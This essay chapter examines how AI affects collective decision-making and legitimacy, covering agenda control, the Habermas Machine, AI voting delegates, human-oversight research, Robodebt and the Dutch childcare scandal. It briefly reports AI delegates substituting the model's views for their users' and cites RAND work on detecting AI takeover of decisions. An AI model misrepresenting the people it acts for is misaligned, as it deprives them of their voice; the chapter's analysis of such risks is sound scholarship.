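A standard proof uses decisive coalitions. The first condition makes the whole group decisive. A coalition that is decisive between one pair of options must be decisive between every pair, and any decisive coalition of two or more people can be divided so that one part is still decisive. Repeating the division eventually leaves one person, Arrow's dictator, who forms a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices.

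The theorem shows which rules are compatible with certain conditions. Moon and Boudreaux are interested in how power shifts over time, and the theorem doesn't predict that it will shift towards such a coalition. Their end state also doesn't have to involve AI. A jury that must be unanimous has a single minimal coalition too, all twelve jurors, and nobody would call that a loss of human agency. The number of coalitions is therefore informative only alongside their size and membership, which is presumably why the model has three metrics.

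### Who writes the options

Majority voting has no dictator, but it doesn't always produce a consistent ranking. Suppose three voters rank three options as follows:

- The first voter prefers A to B and B to C.
- The second prefers B to C and C to A.
- The third prefers C to A and A to B.

Two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The group's preferences form a cycle, although each voter's preferences are consistent.

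Whoever sets the order of votes can then choose the winner, because the option that enters last wins. If the group first votes between A and B, A wins and then loses to C. If it starts with B and C, B wins and then loses to A. If it starts with C and A, C wins and then loses to B. Voters who anticipate this can vote tactically, but the order still matters. For example, when A and B come first, the first two voters know that A would lose to C. Both prefer B to C, so they support B from the start and B wins both votes.

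Cycles are not very common in small groups. If three voters rank three options at random, a cycle arises in 12 of 216 cases, or about 6%. But a person or system that decides which options are on the ballot can change the outcome without a cycle. Suppose most residents of the tenant's district would prefer a plan with family-sized flats to each of the three options that the city system drafted. That plan would have won a series of head-to-head votes in any order, but it couldn't win because the system left it off the ballot.

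Drafting two similar options can also change the result. If 55% of residents want taller buildings but split 30 to 25 between two versions, a low-rise plan wins with 45%. The city can prevent this by letting people rank the options and counting the rankings with a rule that similar options cannot distort, but this doesn't help a plan that isn't on the list.

This can happen even if the system doesn't favour a particular result. Residents may have mentioned family-sized flats in comments about schools, overcrowding or rents. A system that sorts 4,000 comments by main topic could split these requests across three headings and find too few under each to justify an option. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three pathways, because people don't know about the options that AI has excluded.

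Human planners make such mistakes too, and they also decide what goes on the ballot, but a resident can stop a planner after a meeting and ask what happened to the family-sized flats. The city could offer something similar by publishing how the system classified each comment. It could also let residents add a fourth option if they collect, say, 200 signatures. The tenant could then find out whether her neighbours wanted the same thing and, if enough of them did, write the option with them.

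### The Habermas Machine

AI can also help people write a position together. The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought people would reach agreement if they could reason together under ideal conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) tested it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Most of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind.

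Groups of about five people considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote a short opinion. One language model used the opinions to draft many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to simulate an election and showed the group the top statements. The members ranked them and wrote criticisms of the winner, which the system used to produce a new set. The members voted again, then chose between the winning statements from the two rounds. Each question took about 15 minutes.

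To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's in 56% of comparisons. The mediators were ordinary participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, and their groups had no chance to criticise a draft. The machine also wrote longer statements (126 words on average, against 105), though people still endorsed its statements more strongly after the researchers allowed for length. Outside readers found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view. The result shows that the machine is somewhat better than a motivated amateur at writing a statement, but not that it would outperform a professional mediator.

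The discussions also increased agreement. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side, so a group split 80 to 20 scored 60 points. The gap grew by about eight points on average, but not in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. However, an exploratory analysis found a similar shift when participants had preferred a human mediator's statement to the machine's, so the effect may come from mediation in general.

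The study found no sign that the machine drowned out minorities in seeking agreement. Minorities made up 29% of the divided groups on average, and the first statements gave their opinions a weight of 29%. That weight rose to 36% after the round of criticism. People's own positions moved towards the majority somewhat more often than towards the minority.

The researchers repeated the exercise with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, who met online for three one-hour sessions in 2023. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while opinions on Brexit did not change. The sessions did not include the expert testimony that a citizens' assembly normally hears. The machine doesn't check facts, so a group could agree on something false.

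For collective agency, it matters that real people wrote the opinions, criticised the drafts and cast the final votes. The simulated election only decided which drafts they saw. That is still a form of agenda control, but members who found something missing from the first statement could ask for it in the second, while the residents in the zoning vote had no second round.

### Agreement as a goal

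Some critics object to the machine's goal rather than its performance. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with deliberation, in which people work out their positions by talking to each other. On Volpe's reading, even Habermas did not think that deliberation should aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández adds that the choice of target, training data and voting rule builds a view of what deliberation is for into the system. For example, a union preparing for a strike may need to know where its members disagree, and a statement that everyone can accept might hide those disagreements.

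Tessler and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. A group statement can include several opinions, and people may endorse it because they consider it fair, without agreeing with every word. This is a good answer for groups that need a shared starting point, but it is less convincing when the statement becomes the decision, because somebody then has to lose, and careful wording can hide who did.

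*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by members of the same team, points out that the machine's model for predicting people's rankings may be less accurate for those who write in non-standard English, which would in effect give them a weaker vote in the simulated election. The paper suggests showing participants the predictions so that they can correct them. It also acknowledges that participants never meet, so they have little chance to build the trust and empathy they may need to carry out what they agreed.

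In a group of 1,000 residents, nobody can easily check whether the statement is faithful to everyone's opinions, and seeking everybody's approval may make it short and bland. Tessler and colleagues propose dividing the residents into 100 tables of ten. The machine would write a statement of common ground for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, and finally one for the whole group. People could inspect the statements at every level.

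Such a structure can also lose opinions on the way up. If each level followed its majority, 216 of the 1,000 residents (six at each of six tables in each of six clusters) could decide for everyone. The Habermas Machine looks for common ground instead, so the effect should be milder. But if two people at every table wanted family-sized flats, that wish might still disappear at the first level, even though 200 residents shared it.

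### A delegate for every citizen

The Habermas Machine still needs people to read and write, but some proposals would remove that work too. Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, imagines giving each citizen an AI agent that reflects their political views and votes on every law. Citizens could decide how much freedom to give their agents and step in on questions that matter to them. Lavi sees this as a return to direct democracy, which large societies gave up because nobody has time to study every bill.

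The idea of AI delegates has some merit, because people already delegate most political decisions, usually to a representative they choose every few years and share with thousands of others. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) notes that investors in mutual funds typically rely on asset managers to vote for them, often with little input from the investors, and proposes testing AI representatives in shareholder voting. An AI delegate could also be useful without voting. *Building Political Superintelligence*, an essay in favour of the idea, suggests that a delegate could follow council and school board meetings, tell people about decisions that affect them and file comments in their name.

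A small trial of something similar is already running. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents take part in discussions on behalf of their users. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on her views. It can then join discussions without telling her, write an opinion in her name, propose a joint statement and rank other agents' statements. She can change any of this later. By May 2026, 159 agents had submitted 2,404 opinions in 140 discussions.

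Opinions that agents wrote on their own resembled one another more than those based on an interview about the topic. Their average similarity was 0.745, compared with 0.649, on a scale where 1 is the closest possible match in meaning. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions. Low and colleagues suspect that the model's own view of a topic may be replacing what the agent knows about its user. The evidence is thin, since only 33 of the opinions came from interviews on the topic, and people may have agreed with one another. The researchers also didn't ask users what they would have said themselves, which would be the most direct test.

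Users could revise their agents' opinions, but only 8 of the 91 whose agents ran on the site had ever done so. The others may have been satisfied, or they may not have looked. Correcting an agent's notes affected only future discussions, so the user had to find and fix earlier opinions one by one. That could be a lot of work if her agent had joined 50 discussions.

The site's method also tended to produce vague statements. Low and colleagues compared it with nine other ways of writing a joint statement, using two language models as judges. The site's method did best at writing statements the agents would accept, judging by their profiles, but its statements scored only about 2 out of 5 for being specific enough to act on. A single model told to be specific scored higher on specificity, but its statements represented the agents less well overall. Human committees also have to choose between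 being specific and representing everyone, but their members can argue about which vague sentence to make precise.

If many delegates run on the same model, their errors may not cancel out. Suppose 3,000 people in a town use delegates, and each delegate has a 10% chance of voting against its user's wishes, so about 300 votes are wrong. If the errors are independent and equally likely to help either side, one side will typically get around 17 more wrong votes than the other. If the model is biased toward one side, nearly all 300 could go to that side, even though each delegate's error rate is still 10%.

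*Building Political Superintelligence* gives reasons to take such shared errors seriously. In one experiment, AI recommendations on shareholder votes matched those of professional advisers quite well, but small changes in a proposal's wording could easily reverse them. The essay also reports that agents' stated political views shifted after repetitive work. It points out that model companies, not voters, control the agents, which leaves open whether a delegate would faithfully file a complaint against the company that runs it. The essay still treats these as problems that designers can solve, and recommends starting with low-stakes votes.

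Lavi's main worry is that somebody powerful would have to set the system up and then give up power to it, which powerful people rarely do. Lavi answers that the idea has a small chance of success, but only if people develop it. This is a reason to do research, but a city can't use it to decide whether to adopt the system.

### Publics as well as opinions

Some political scientists think delegates and mediators start from the wrong picture of democracy. Both kinds of system collect opinions that people supposedly already have and look for the best way to combine them. But people form many of their political opinions in families, unions, congregations and parties. In these groups they learn what they have in common with others, what they are willing to give up, and whom they can trust to keep a bargain. The philosopher John Dewey called such a group a public. In his account, a public forms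 when people affected by the same problem recognise it and act together to deal with it.

Doctors and scientists dominated the early debate over a new algorithm for allocating donated kidneys in the United States, but patients and donor families gained a place in it. The participants had different ideas of fairness and argued about them for at least a decade. Few got everything they wanted, but most could accept the result. Many of the opinions that mattered came out of the argument, and so did people's willingness to live with the outcome. An AI system that collected opinions at the start and drafted a compromise in seconds would have saved years by skipping that argument.

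Organised groups can also make others listen. A government may face no consequences for ignoring a well-written statement from 200 randomly chosen citizens, but a tenants' union is harder to ignore because its members can withhold their rent, campaign and come back next year. The losers of an election also accept the result partly because their party will still exist to contest the next one. A set of personal delegates lacks this continuity because it assembles for a vote and leaves no organisation behind.

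This reply is a good argument against replacing politics with aggregation, but not against every use of AI. Organised groups can be slow and unequal, and people with three jobs or small children often cannot attend their meetings. A tenants' association could use software to translate messages between members, summarise a long planning document or find out who else has a broken boiler. Used this way, the software would help people form a public. The tenant's agent would also help if it told her that 40 of her neighbours have the same complaint, but not if it only settled her lease.

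### What a count of seats leaves out

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that governments consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions, for instance in democratic government, the armed forces and critical infrastructure. In the committee of five, if a majority counts only when it includes at least two humans, the two AI systems that vote alike need the support of two people to win, instead of one. Their combined share of the voting power falls from a half to a quarter, and each human's rises from a sixth to a quarter.

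Under a stricter rule, where a majority must include all three humans, the AI systems lose all their power, but each person can block any decision. The committee then has just one minimal coalition, so it formally meets the model's description of the end state. It might also stop deciding anything, which would itself be a loss of collective agency. The threshold therefore has to suit the decision. Requiring everyone's agreement makes sense for launching a weapon, but much less sense for repairing a road.

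Thresholds also count seats, but influence often comes from persuasion. Suppose one of the three humans always follows the AI systems' recommendation because she is busy and their advice is usually good. The systems then control three of the five votes and win every time under ordinary majority rule, although humans hold most of the seats. Under the two-human threshold, they need only one more person's vote. The model's third pathway covers the choice of options, but two committees with the same members and options can still differ in how much people think for themselves.

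Few institutions have rules as clear as the committee's. When a council approves a building, the councillors vote, but officials have written the recommendation, lawyers have ruled out some alternatives, and the developer has threatened to leave. Listing the decisive coalitions would require judging how much each of these mattered. The tenant's benefit decision is even harder to analyze, since nobody voted on it. The metrics will probably be most useful for boards, courts and parliaments with formal votes, and least useful for the everyday administration where AI is already common.

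Boudreaux's more practical suggestions partly avoid this problem. In the interview, he proposes tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks a system handles. An institution can record all of these without listing any coalitions. But if officials override a model in only 1% of cases, that could mean either that the model is very good or that nobody is checking its recommendations. An auditor could tell the difference by slipping 50 recommendations with known mistakes into the ordinary work and counting how many the officials catch.

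In June 2026, RAND was still developing what Boudreaux calls agency audits. He envisages using them to assess how each new model might affect human decision-making, alongside existing tests for risks such as cyberattacks. Testing the model alone would miss a great deal, because the same model may correct spelling in one office and draft ballot options in another. An audit of the zoning system would therefore have to examine how the city uses it. The auditor could run the system several times on the same 4,000 comments with slightly different instructions. If family-sized flats appeared among the options in some runs but not others, then whether residents could vote for them would have depended on how an instruction was worded.

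Residents could also take part earlier, before there is anything to audit. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should have a collective say throughout an AI system's development, starting with whether to use one at all. The paper offers a way to analyse such decisions but doesn't propose particular procedures. The city could apply the idea by holding a public meeting on the drafting system's instructions before the comments come in. Few people would attend a meeting on how to sort comments, but a tenants' association could send a representative.

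## Legitimacy, and the right to understand and contest a decision

A public meeting gives residents a say before the city uses its drafting system. The tenant needs something else from the council that cut her housing benefit, because the cut took effect before she heard of it and applies whether or not she agrees. Power of this kind is legitimate if those who hold it have a right to it and use it in the right way. Whether a decision is legitimate is a separate question from whether it is correct. A court that follows every rule can legitimately convict an innocent man, while a mob has no right to punish even the real thief.

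### Danaher's threat of algocracy

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher argues that public decisions can lose legitimacy when governments rely heavily on algorithms. He separates two complaints about such systems. Hiddenness, mainly a privacy complaint, means that authorities collect and use people's data without their knowledge or consent. Opacity means that people cannot follow the reasoning behind a decision. The tenant may have agreed to let the council use her payroll records and still have no idea how it used them to set her new benefit. Danaher's argument is about opacity, though he thinks hiddenness has received most of the attention.

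The argument is modelled on one that the philosopher David Estlund examined about epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. If political decisions can be better or worse whatever procedure produced them, and some people are better than others at judging them, then decisions would seem to be more legitimate if those people had most of the power. Estlund rejects that conclusion. A dietitian may know what her neighbours should eat, but this does not entitle her to decide what they eat. People who have to obey a decision are owed a justification that they can understand and reasonably accept.

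An algorithm can take the place of the experts. A tax office might adopt one because it finds evaders whom inspectors miss, and then defer to it more and more. Danaher's own argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A decision-making procedure is legitimate only if people can take part in it and comprehend it.
2. The more governments rely on algorithms, the less room people have to do either.
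3. This reliance therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

He calls it a threat because he thinks results matter too. Judging by procedure alone would make a respectful process legitimate even if it predictably led to disaster, while judging by results alone would make it legitimate to torture witnesses, provided this produced accurate verdicts. An algorithm's accuracy therefore counts in its favour, and may sometimes outweigh its opacity.

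Danaher illustrates the danger with Amazon's warehouses, some of which use "chaotic storage". An algorithm assigns each item to any free shelf, so a kettle may end up next to a novel. The workers know that this saves space and time, but they can't find anything without the algorithm's directions. Their dependence was a side effect of the company's pursuit of efficiency. Danaher fears that governments will drift into the same dependence by adding one sensible system after another.

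### How much people need to understand

The first premise may seem to ask too much, since few people ever understood how clerks calculated their benefits. But Danaher thinks it isn't enough to know roughly what a system does, for example that it picks out likely tax evaders, because people subject to coercion must be able to examine and criticise the factors it uses. They don't need to know every detail, but he doesn't say exactly how much they do need to know.

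Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, imagines a town that uses a computer to appoint 100 litter constables at random, in secret and without keeping a record. When one of them orders a passer-by to pick up a wrapper, she can't tell whether he is a constable or a busybody. Lazar thinks the town has failed to give him any authority, because authority depends partly on people being able to know who has it. He concludes that governing power must meet a publicity requirement. A reasonably competent citizen must be able to work out whether the people who govern her have the right to do so and are following the proper rules. She needs an explanation good enough for that purpose, and that explanation rarely needs to include the inner workings of a model.

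Lazar holds that governments owe such explanations mainly to the political community, and only partly to the person concerned. They need not explain every decision in advance, as long as they could if asked, and explaining the system as a whole is sometimes enough. This makes the requirement practical, but a report showing that the council's model is lawful and usually right would satisfy many citizens without telling the tenant why she lost 70 a month. Lazar accepts that a decision may need its own explanation when the stakes for the individual are high, as they are when someone on housing benefit loses 70 a month.

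Another objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation. A patient would sensibly choose a drug that works for unknown reasons over a less effective one that doctors understand. Lazar replies that trials can measure how well the drug works, patients generally have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctor and patient want the same thing. Public decisions often lack these advantages. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail because a model predicts another arrest, nobody can find out what the defendant would have done if released.

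Housing benefit falls between the two. An auditor can check the tenant's income against her payslips, so the council could measure its model's accuracy quite well. But the council saves money when the model sets her benefit too low, so its interests differ from hers. That is a good reason to let her see the calculation even if the model is right 98% of the time.

### Human offices are opaque too

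Decisions made by people can be opaque too, although the second premise implies a contrast with them. A caseworker may be tired or prejudiced, or dislike a claimant's tone, and she may think of the reasons she writes down only after deciding. The Dutch officials who gave girls smaller student grants were hardly transparent. If opacity makes algorithms illegitimate, human offices may never have been legitimate either.

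Lazar answers that citizens need to know which procedure an official followed, what evidence she used, what rationale she gave, whether she treated similar cases alike and whether she was authorised to decide. They don't need access to her private thoughts, and her office can answer these questions without it. This is a convincing defence of human offices, but it also weakens Danaher's second premise, because a council could answer the same questions about its software. Lazar thinks such explanations are already technically possible.

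Danaher gives three reasons why governments may not provide them. Companies and agencies keep their systems secret, machine learning finds patterns that even programmers cannot interpret, and each new program is built on many others. Chomanski (2022), in *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, distinguishes opacity that people could overcome by learning to read code from the opacity of black boxes, which may be permanent. Secrecy differs from both, since a council can refuse to buy a system whose supplier won't disclose the rules. The second premise is therefore true of many systems as governments now buy and run them, but not of algorithms in general.

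Another objection is that the real threat comes from the people who design the systems. Danaher replies that even the designers may not understand the result, and that if they do, rule by algorithm has merely become rule by experts, which is the problem Estlund started with.

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, questions the inference that rule by algorithm is illegitimate because it is opaque. On this view, opacity does harm indirectly, by leading rulers to violate duties and rights. For example, an official who conceals her reasons wrongs a claimant who has a right to hear them. But an algorithm does not seem to have duties in the relevant sense, so standards made for human rulers may apply to it with less force. Volkov concludes that critics need a new account of what makes rule by algorithm illegitimate.

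The natural reply is that the duties belong to the council. It owed the tenant reasons when clerks calculated her benefit, and it still owes them after buying software to do this. Volkov's objection is stronger against an imaginary government with no people behind the system. Even then, Lazar thinks one could ask whether the system has a right to govern.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) takes the opposite view from Volkov and treats opacity as a defect in itself, because legitimacy depends on whether people can recognise power as rightful. The two positions would differ over a secret system that gave everyone exactly the benefit the law provides. In practice the difference is smaller, because claimants would need an explanation to find out that the system was so reliable.

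### The right ends are not enough

Even if the council's model were accurate and the council explained it well, Lazar would still ask how the council uses its power and who gave it that power. He thinks that good ends answer only the question of what power is for. If nothing constrains a ruler who acts well, people still live with the risk that he will stop, and they have no way to hold him to account. A justification by costs and benefits leaves out these problems, so it is enough only in rare emergencies when unaccountable power is the only way to prevent something terrible.

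Lazar uses "procedure" to mean that those in power keep within set limits, apply public rules consistently, and let people see and respond to the evidence against them. He uses "authority" to mean that the community has authorised these particular people through democratic institutions. For example, Lazar finds that the Oversight Board that reviews Facebook's decisions about posts has impeccable procedures and often makes reasonable decisions, but he thinks it has no authority to govern because the company set it up on its own initiative.

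A public office can lose authority when it delegates work. Governments left much of the enforcement of online copyright to platforms, which risk liability if they leave pirated material up but risk little if they remove too much. Lazar argues that the platforms therefore remove too much, and in effect rewrite copyright law without permission. The council's supplier may have done something similar when it decided how to treat overtime. To find out, the tenant would need an audit trail showing who made that decision and who had authorised them to do so.

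Using these systems is weak evidence of consenting to them. MacInnes, in *Algorithms and the justification of power*, reports Lazar's argument that most people cannot reasonably avoid the large platforms in daily life, and that those who do still live with the platforms' effects on everyone else. The evidence is even weaker when a council uses such a system, because the tenant cannot take her claim to a competitor.

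Lazar also thinks that people need a chance to resist when formal limits on power fail. The law usually leaves them that chance, because it relies on most people complying voluntarily. If the council sent the tenant a bill for 70, she could refuse to pay and argue her case before a judge, but she can't refuse if the model reduces her next payment instead.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much harm a simple calculation can do. The Department of Human Services developed it to recover overpaid welfare benefits, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview from APRA, the country's banking regulator. The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019, looked for overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, and relied heavily on "income averaging".

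Recipients reported their income every fortnight, while the tax office had only totals for the whole year. Averaging spread each total evenly over 26 fortnights. A student might earn 2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other half, reporting everything correctly. The program divides her yearly income of 26,000 by 26 and counts 1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, so it calculates that the government overpaid her. The method is accurate for people with steady earnings, but people who need benefits for part of a year seldom have steady earnings.

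The scheme sent these debt notices without human oversight, as The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’* describes. Recipients who disagreed had to prove what they had earned, often with payslips several years old. According to Mortgage Business, the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The government collected over A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, The New Daily (2023) reports.

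People contested the debts, and many won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that numerous tribunal decisions rejected income averaging, and that several oversight bodies held inquiries, while the scheme continued. A tribunal decision cancelled one person's debt but did not bind the department in the next case. The government did not stop raising debts solely on averaged income until November 2019, when it faced a legal challenge in the Federal Court. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced all debts based on averaging to zero, according to a summary of the Royal Commission's report.

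That commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, heard 115 witnesses and reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in Prime Minister of Australia, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). In her preface, Holmes described averaging without other evidence as "patently unreliable" (reprinted in Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023). The inquiry heard that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal. It found that Robodebt had pushed vulnerable people further into debt and caused multiple suicides (Reuters, 2025). The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it (Gallagher, Rowland and Plibersek, *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report*).

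In the first settlement, the government agreed to repay A$751 million plus A$112 million in interest, according to a timeline in The Conversation. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a second settlement worth another A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. These sums add up to about A$1.34 billion. Reuters gives a total of A$2.4 billion for repayment and compensation, which probably includes debts the government cancelled before anyone paid them.

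The program did the arithmetic it was built to do, although Reuters blames "a faulty automated algorithm". Officials and ministers chose averaging, made recipients disprove their debts and carried on despite warnings. Automation removed the step at which a caseworker might have phoned an employer, and made it cheap to send out hundreds of thousands of wrong notices. The method was simple enough to understand, but I-CONnect makes the general point that even fairly simple welfare systems can be extremely hard to understand or contest, especially for vulnerable people.

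Robodebt failed most clearly on reversal. A persistent recipient could get her own debt cancelled, but for over four years recipients together could not stop the scheme. It also failed on understanding, because many recipients could not see how the department had calculated their debts. It failed on authorship nationally, because officials applied a different income rule from the one parliament had written. Recipients also had hardly any influence, because a person who reported every dollar correctly could receive the same notice as one who had cheated.

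### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Machine learning played a part in the Netherlands, but people made the most destructive rule. The Dutch tax authority pays parents an advance towards the cost of childcare and checks later whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a model trained on past cases to give applications a risk score, and officials examined those with high scores. The model's indicators included whether the applicant was a Dutch national. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials received no information about why an application had scored highly.

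A separate team looked for fraud by groups. In the best-known case, it stopped payments to more than 200 families because they used the same childminding agency, without first establishing that each family had done something wrong. The team chose these families itself, so their treatment cannot be attributed to the risk model.

The "all or nothing" rule ruined many parents. A parent who couldn't prove that she had paid her full share of the childcare costs lost the entire allowance for the year. Someone who had received 10,000 euros and couldn't prove that she had paid 200 euros of her own contribution might have to repay all 10,000. The authority also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, and then refused them a payment plan. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019.

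In December 2020 a parliamentary committee reported in *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice") that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It criticised ministers, civil servants, the administrative courts and parliament itself. The government resigned in January 2021. The Dutch data protection authority had found the use of nationality data unlawful and discriminatory, and in December 2021 it fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and promised each at least 30,000 euros.

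The model influenced which parents officials investigated, but the possible consequences were set by human policy. If officials had picked parents at random, the burden on people without Dutch nationality would have been smaller, but the repayment rule would have been just as ruinous for whoever they picked. If the rule had been proportionate and the model the same, the selection would still have been discriminatory, but a parent who made a 200-euro mistake might have had to repay only that amount.

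Parents had little chance of understanding the decisions. Officials did not know why the model had flagged a family, and when some parents asked for their files, the tax authority gave them largely blacked-out pages. Parents could appeal all the way to the highest court, but they could not get the decisions reversed because that court agreed with the rule. Honest parents also had little influence over the result once the authority had lost trust in them.

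It is less clear whether the public authored the policy. Parliament had passed the law, and many politicians demanded a tougher approach after a much-publicised fraud in 2013, so voters arguably got the strictness they had asked for. A democracy can authorise a harsh policy, which is one reason why Lazar's demand for fair procedure is more than a demand for authorisation.

The Dutch case also complicates Danaher's emphasis on comprehension. The judges understood the all-or-nothing rule and upheld it for years. Parents needed an explanation, but also a court willing to consider whether the rule was proportionate.

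Individual appeals also can't easily reveal a pattern. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) argues that even when people can contest each of a welfare system's decisions, the system can put certain groups at a disadvantage that shows only when the decisions are examined together. A parent without Dutch nationality could not have proved discrimination from her own file, because she would have needed to know how often the model flagged other people.

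### Resisting or accommodating algorithms

Danaher doubts that governments should respond by giving up such systems, because the technology that feeds them is already everywhere and he thinks some of the benefits are worth having. An understaffed tax office, for example, can recover money for public services by searching its records for patterns inspectors would miss. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that automation can also protect minorities by leaving less room for officials' prejudices. Danaher accepts this only in part, since programmers can build the same prejudices into the code, as the Dutch risk model illustrates.

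He also doubts that people could be helped to understand the systems if they were kept. Drugs or implants that improved human thinking might raise ordinary citizens to the level of experts, but would hardly let them understand a model with billions of components. Citizens could record their dealings with officials, but the recordings would not show what a program did with their data. Merging human minds with computers is speculative, and might leave little of the individual it was meant to protect.

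The most realistic of these proposals is to give everyone an AI assistant that interprets the systems that govern them. Danaher objects that citizens would depend on whoever made the assistant. He also points to chess teams that paired people with computers, where strong players were sometimes at a disadvantage because they second-guessed the computer too often. People might end up deferring to their own software as well as the government's.

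The proposal looks better now than when he made these objections, because a language model can put an official letter into plain words and draft an appeal in a minute. If the tenant's assistant asked whether she had worked any overtime lately, it might well find the mistake. But the assistant would be guessing unless the council disclosed the calculation, and even a persuasive appeal would help only if someone read it.

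The remaining remedy is human review, which is the oldest and the one legislators use most often. Danaher questions it because a reviewer can't interpret a system that nobody can interpret, and if experts can, citizens and judges must rely on them. He still suggests that a legal right to review, combined with some way of improving people's understanding, may be the best hope.

### Can a human reviewer catch the errors?

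In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and policy scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and found three main approaches to human oversight. Some policies restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials be free to depart from an algorithm's advice, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful".

Green argues that all three assume people can tell when an algorithm is wrong, which the evidence does not support. People often defer to bad advice and at other times override good advice, so requiring their involvement does not guarantee their judgement. The policies also do harm, because a nominal human check makes it easier to adopt a faulty system and puts the blame on the official who approved its output.

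Recent experiments mostly support him. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a 2025 study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending choices with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness and wanted guidance on when to overrule the system.

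In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job applicants using simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, participants chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. The participants were not professional recruiters with a reputation to protect, which may have made them more willing to follow the recommendations.

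Expertise does not seem to protect people from bad AI advice. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had been trained to use AI diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on average, compared with about 85% for those who got correct advice. The trial was small and involved no real patients, but it tested whether doctors can catch an AI's errors, which human oversight depends on.

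However, some evidence suggests that removing people because they are imperfect reviewers could make decisions worse. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, analysed a trial in Wisconsin in which a judge saw an algorithm's risk assessment in randomly selected cases. The assessment did not significantly improve the judge's decisions about cash bail, but the algorithm's recommendations alone would have been worse than the judge's decisions. The trial involved only one judge, so it is a narrow basis for any general claim.

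In the hiring, lending and medical experiments, reviewers got a recommendation along with each case, but nobody affected by the decision was there to dispute it. In an appeal, the person affected says what she thinks went wrong and brings evidence that the system never had. The Australian tribunals rejected income averaging many times because recipients and their lawyers had raised the problem. So Green's evidence is strong against routine approval as a safeguard, but much weaker against a right to appeal to someone independent.

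Green proposes that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show by experiment that any planned human oversight works, before the public or its representatives decide whether to approve it. This would have been useful in Australia, where a modest test on people with irregular earnings would have exposed the problem with averaging. But it could be expensive for a small council with dozens of systems, and elected bodies can approve bad policies, as the Dutch parliament did. Prior approval is therefore useful alongside appeals but a poor substitute for them.

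### The law in the European Union

When Danaher wrote, European law already gave people a right to human review of certain automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has since replaced that rule. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented.

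If an organisation relies on contract or consent to justify an automated decision, the person affected can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, as is common with public benefits, that law must provide suitable safeguards. The tenant's protection would therefore depend partly on her country's legislation.

According to European data protection authorities, having an employee click "approve" doesn't stop a decision from being "solely" automated. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the result, and must actually consider the case. The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The Court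 held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, the Dutch risk scores might count as decisions if officials largely relied on them, though a score that only triggers a genuine investigation is less like the SCHUFA case.

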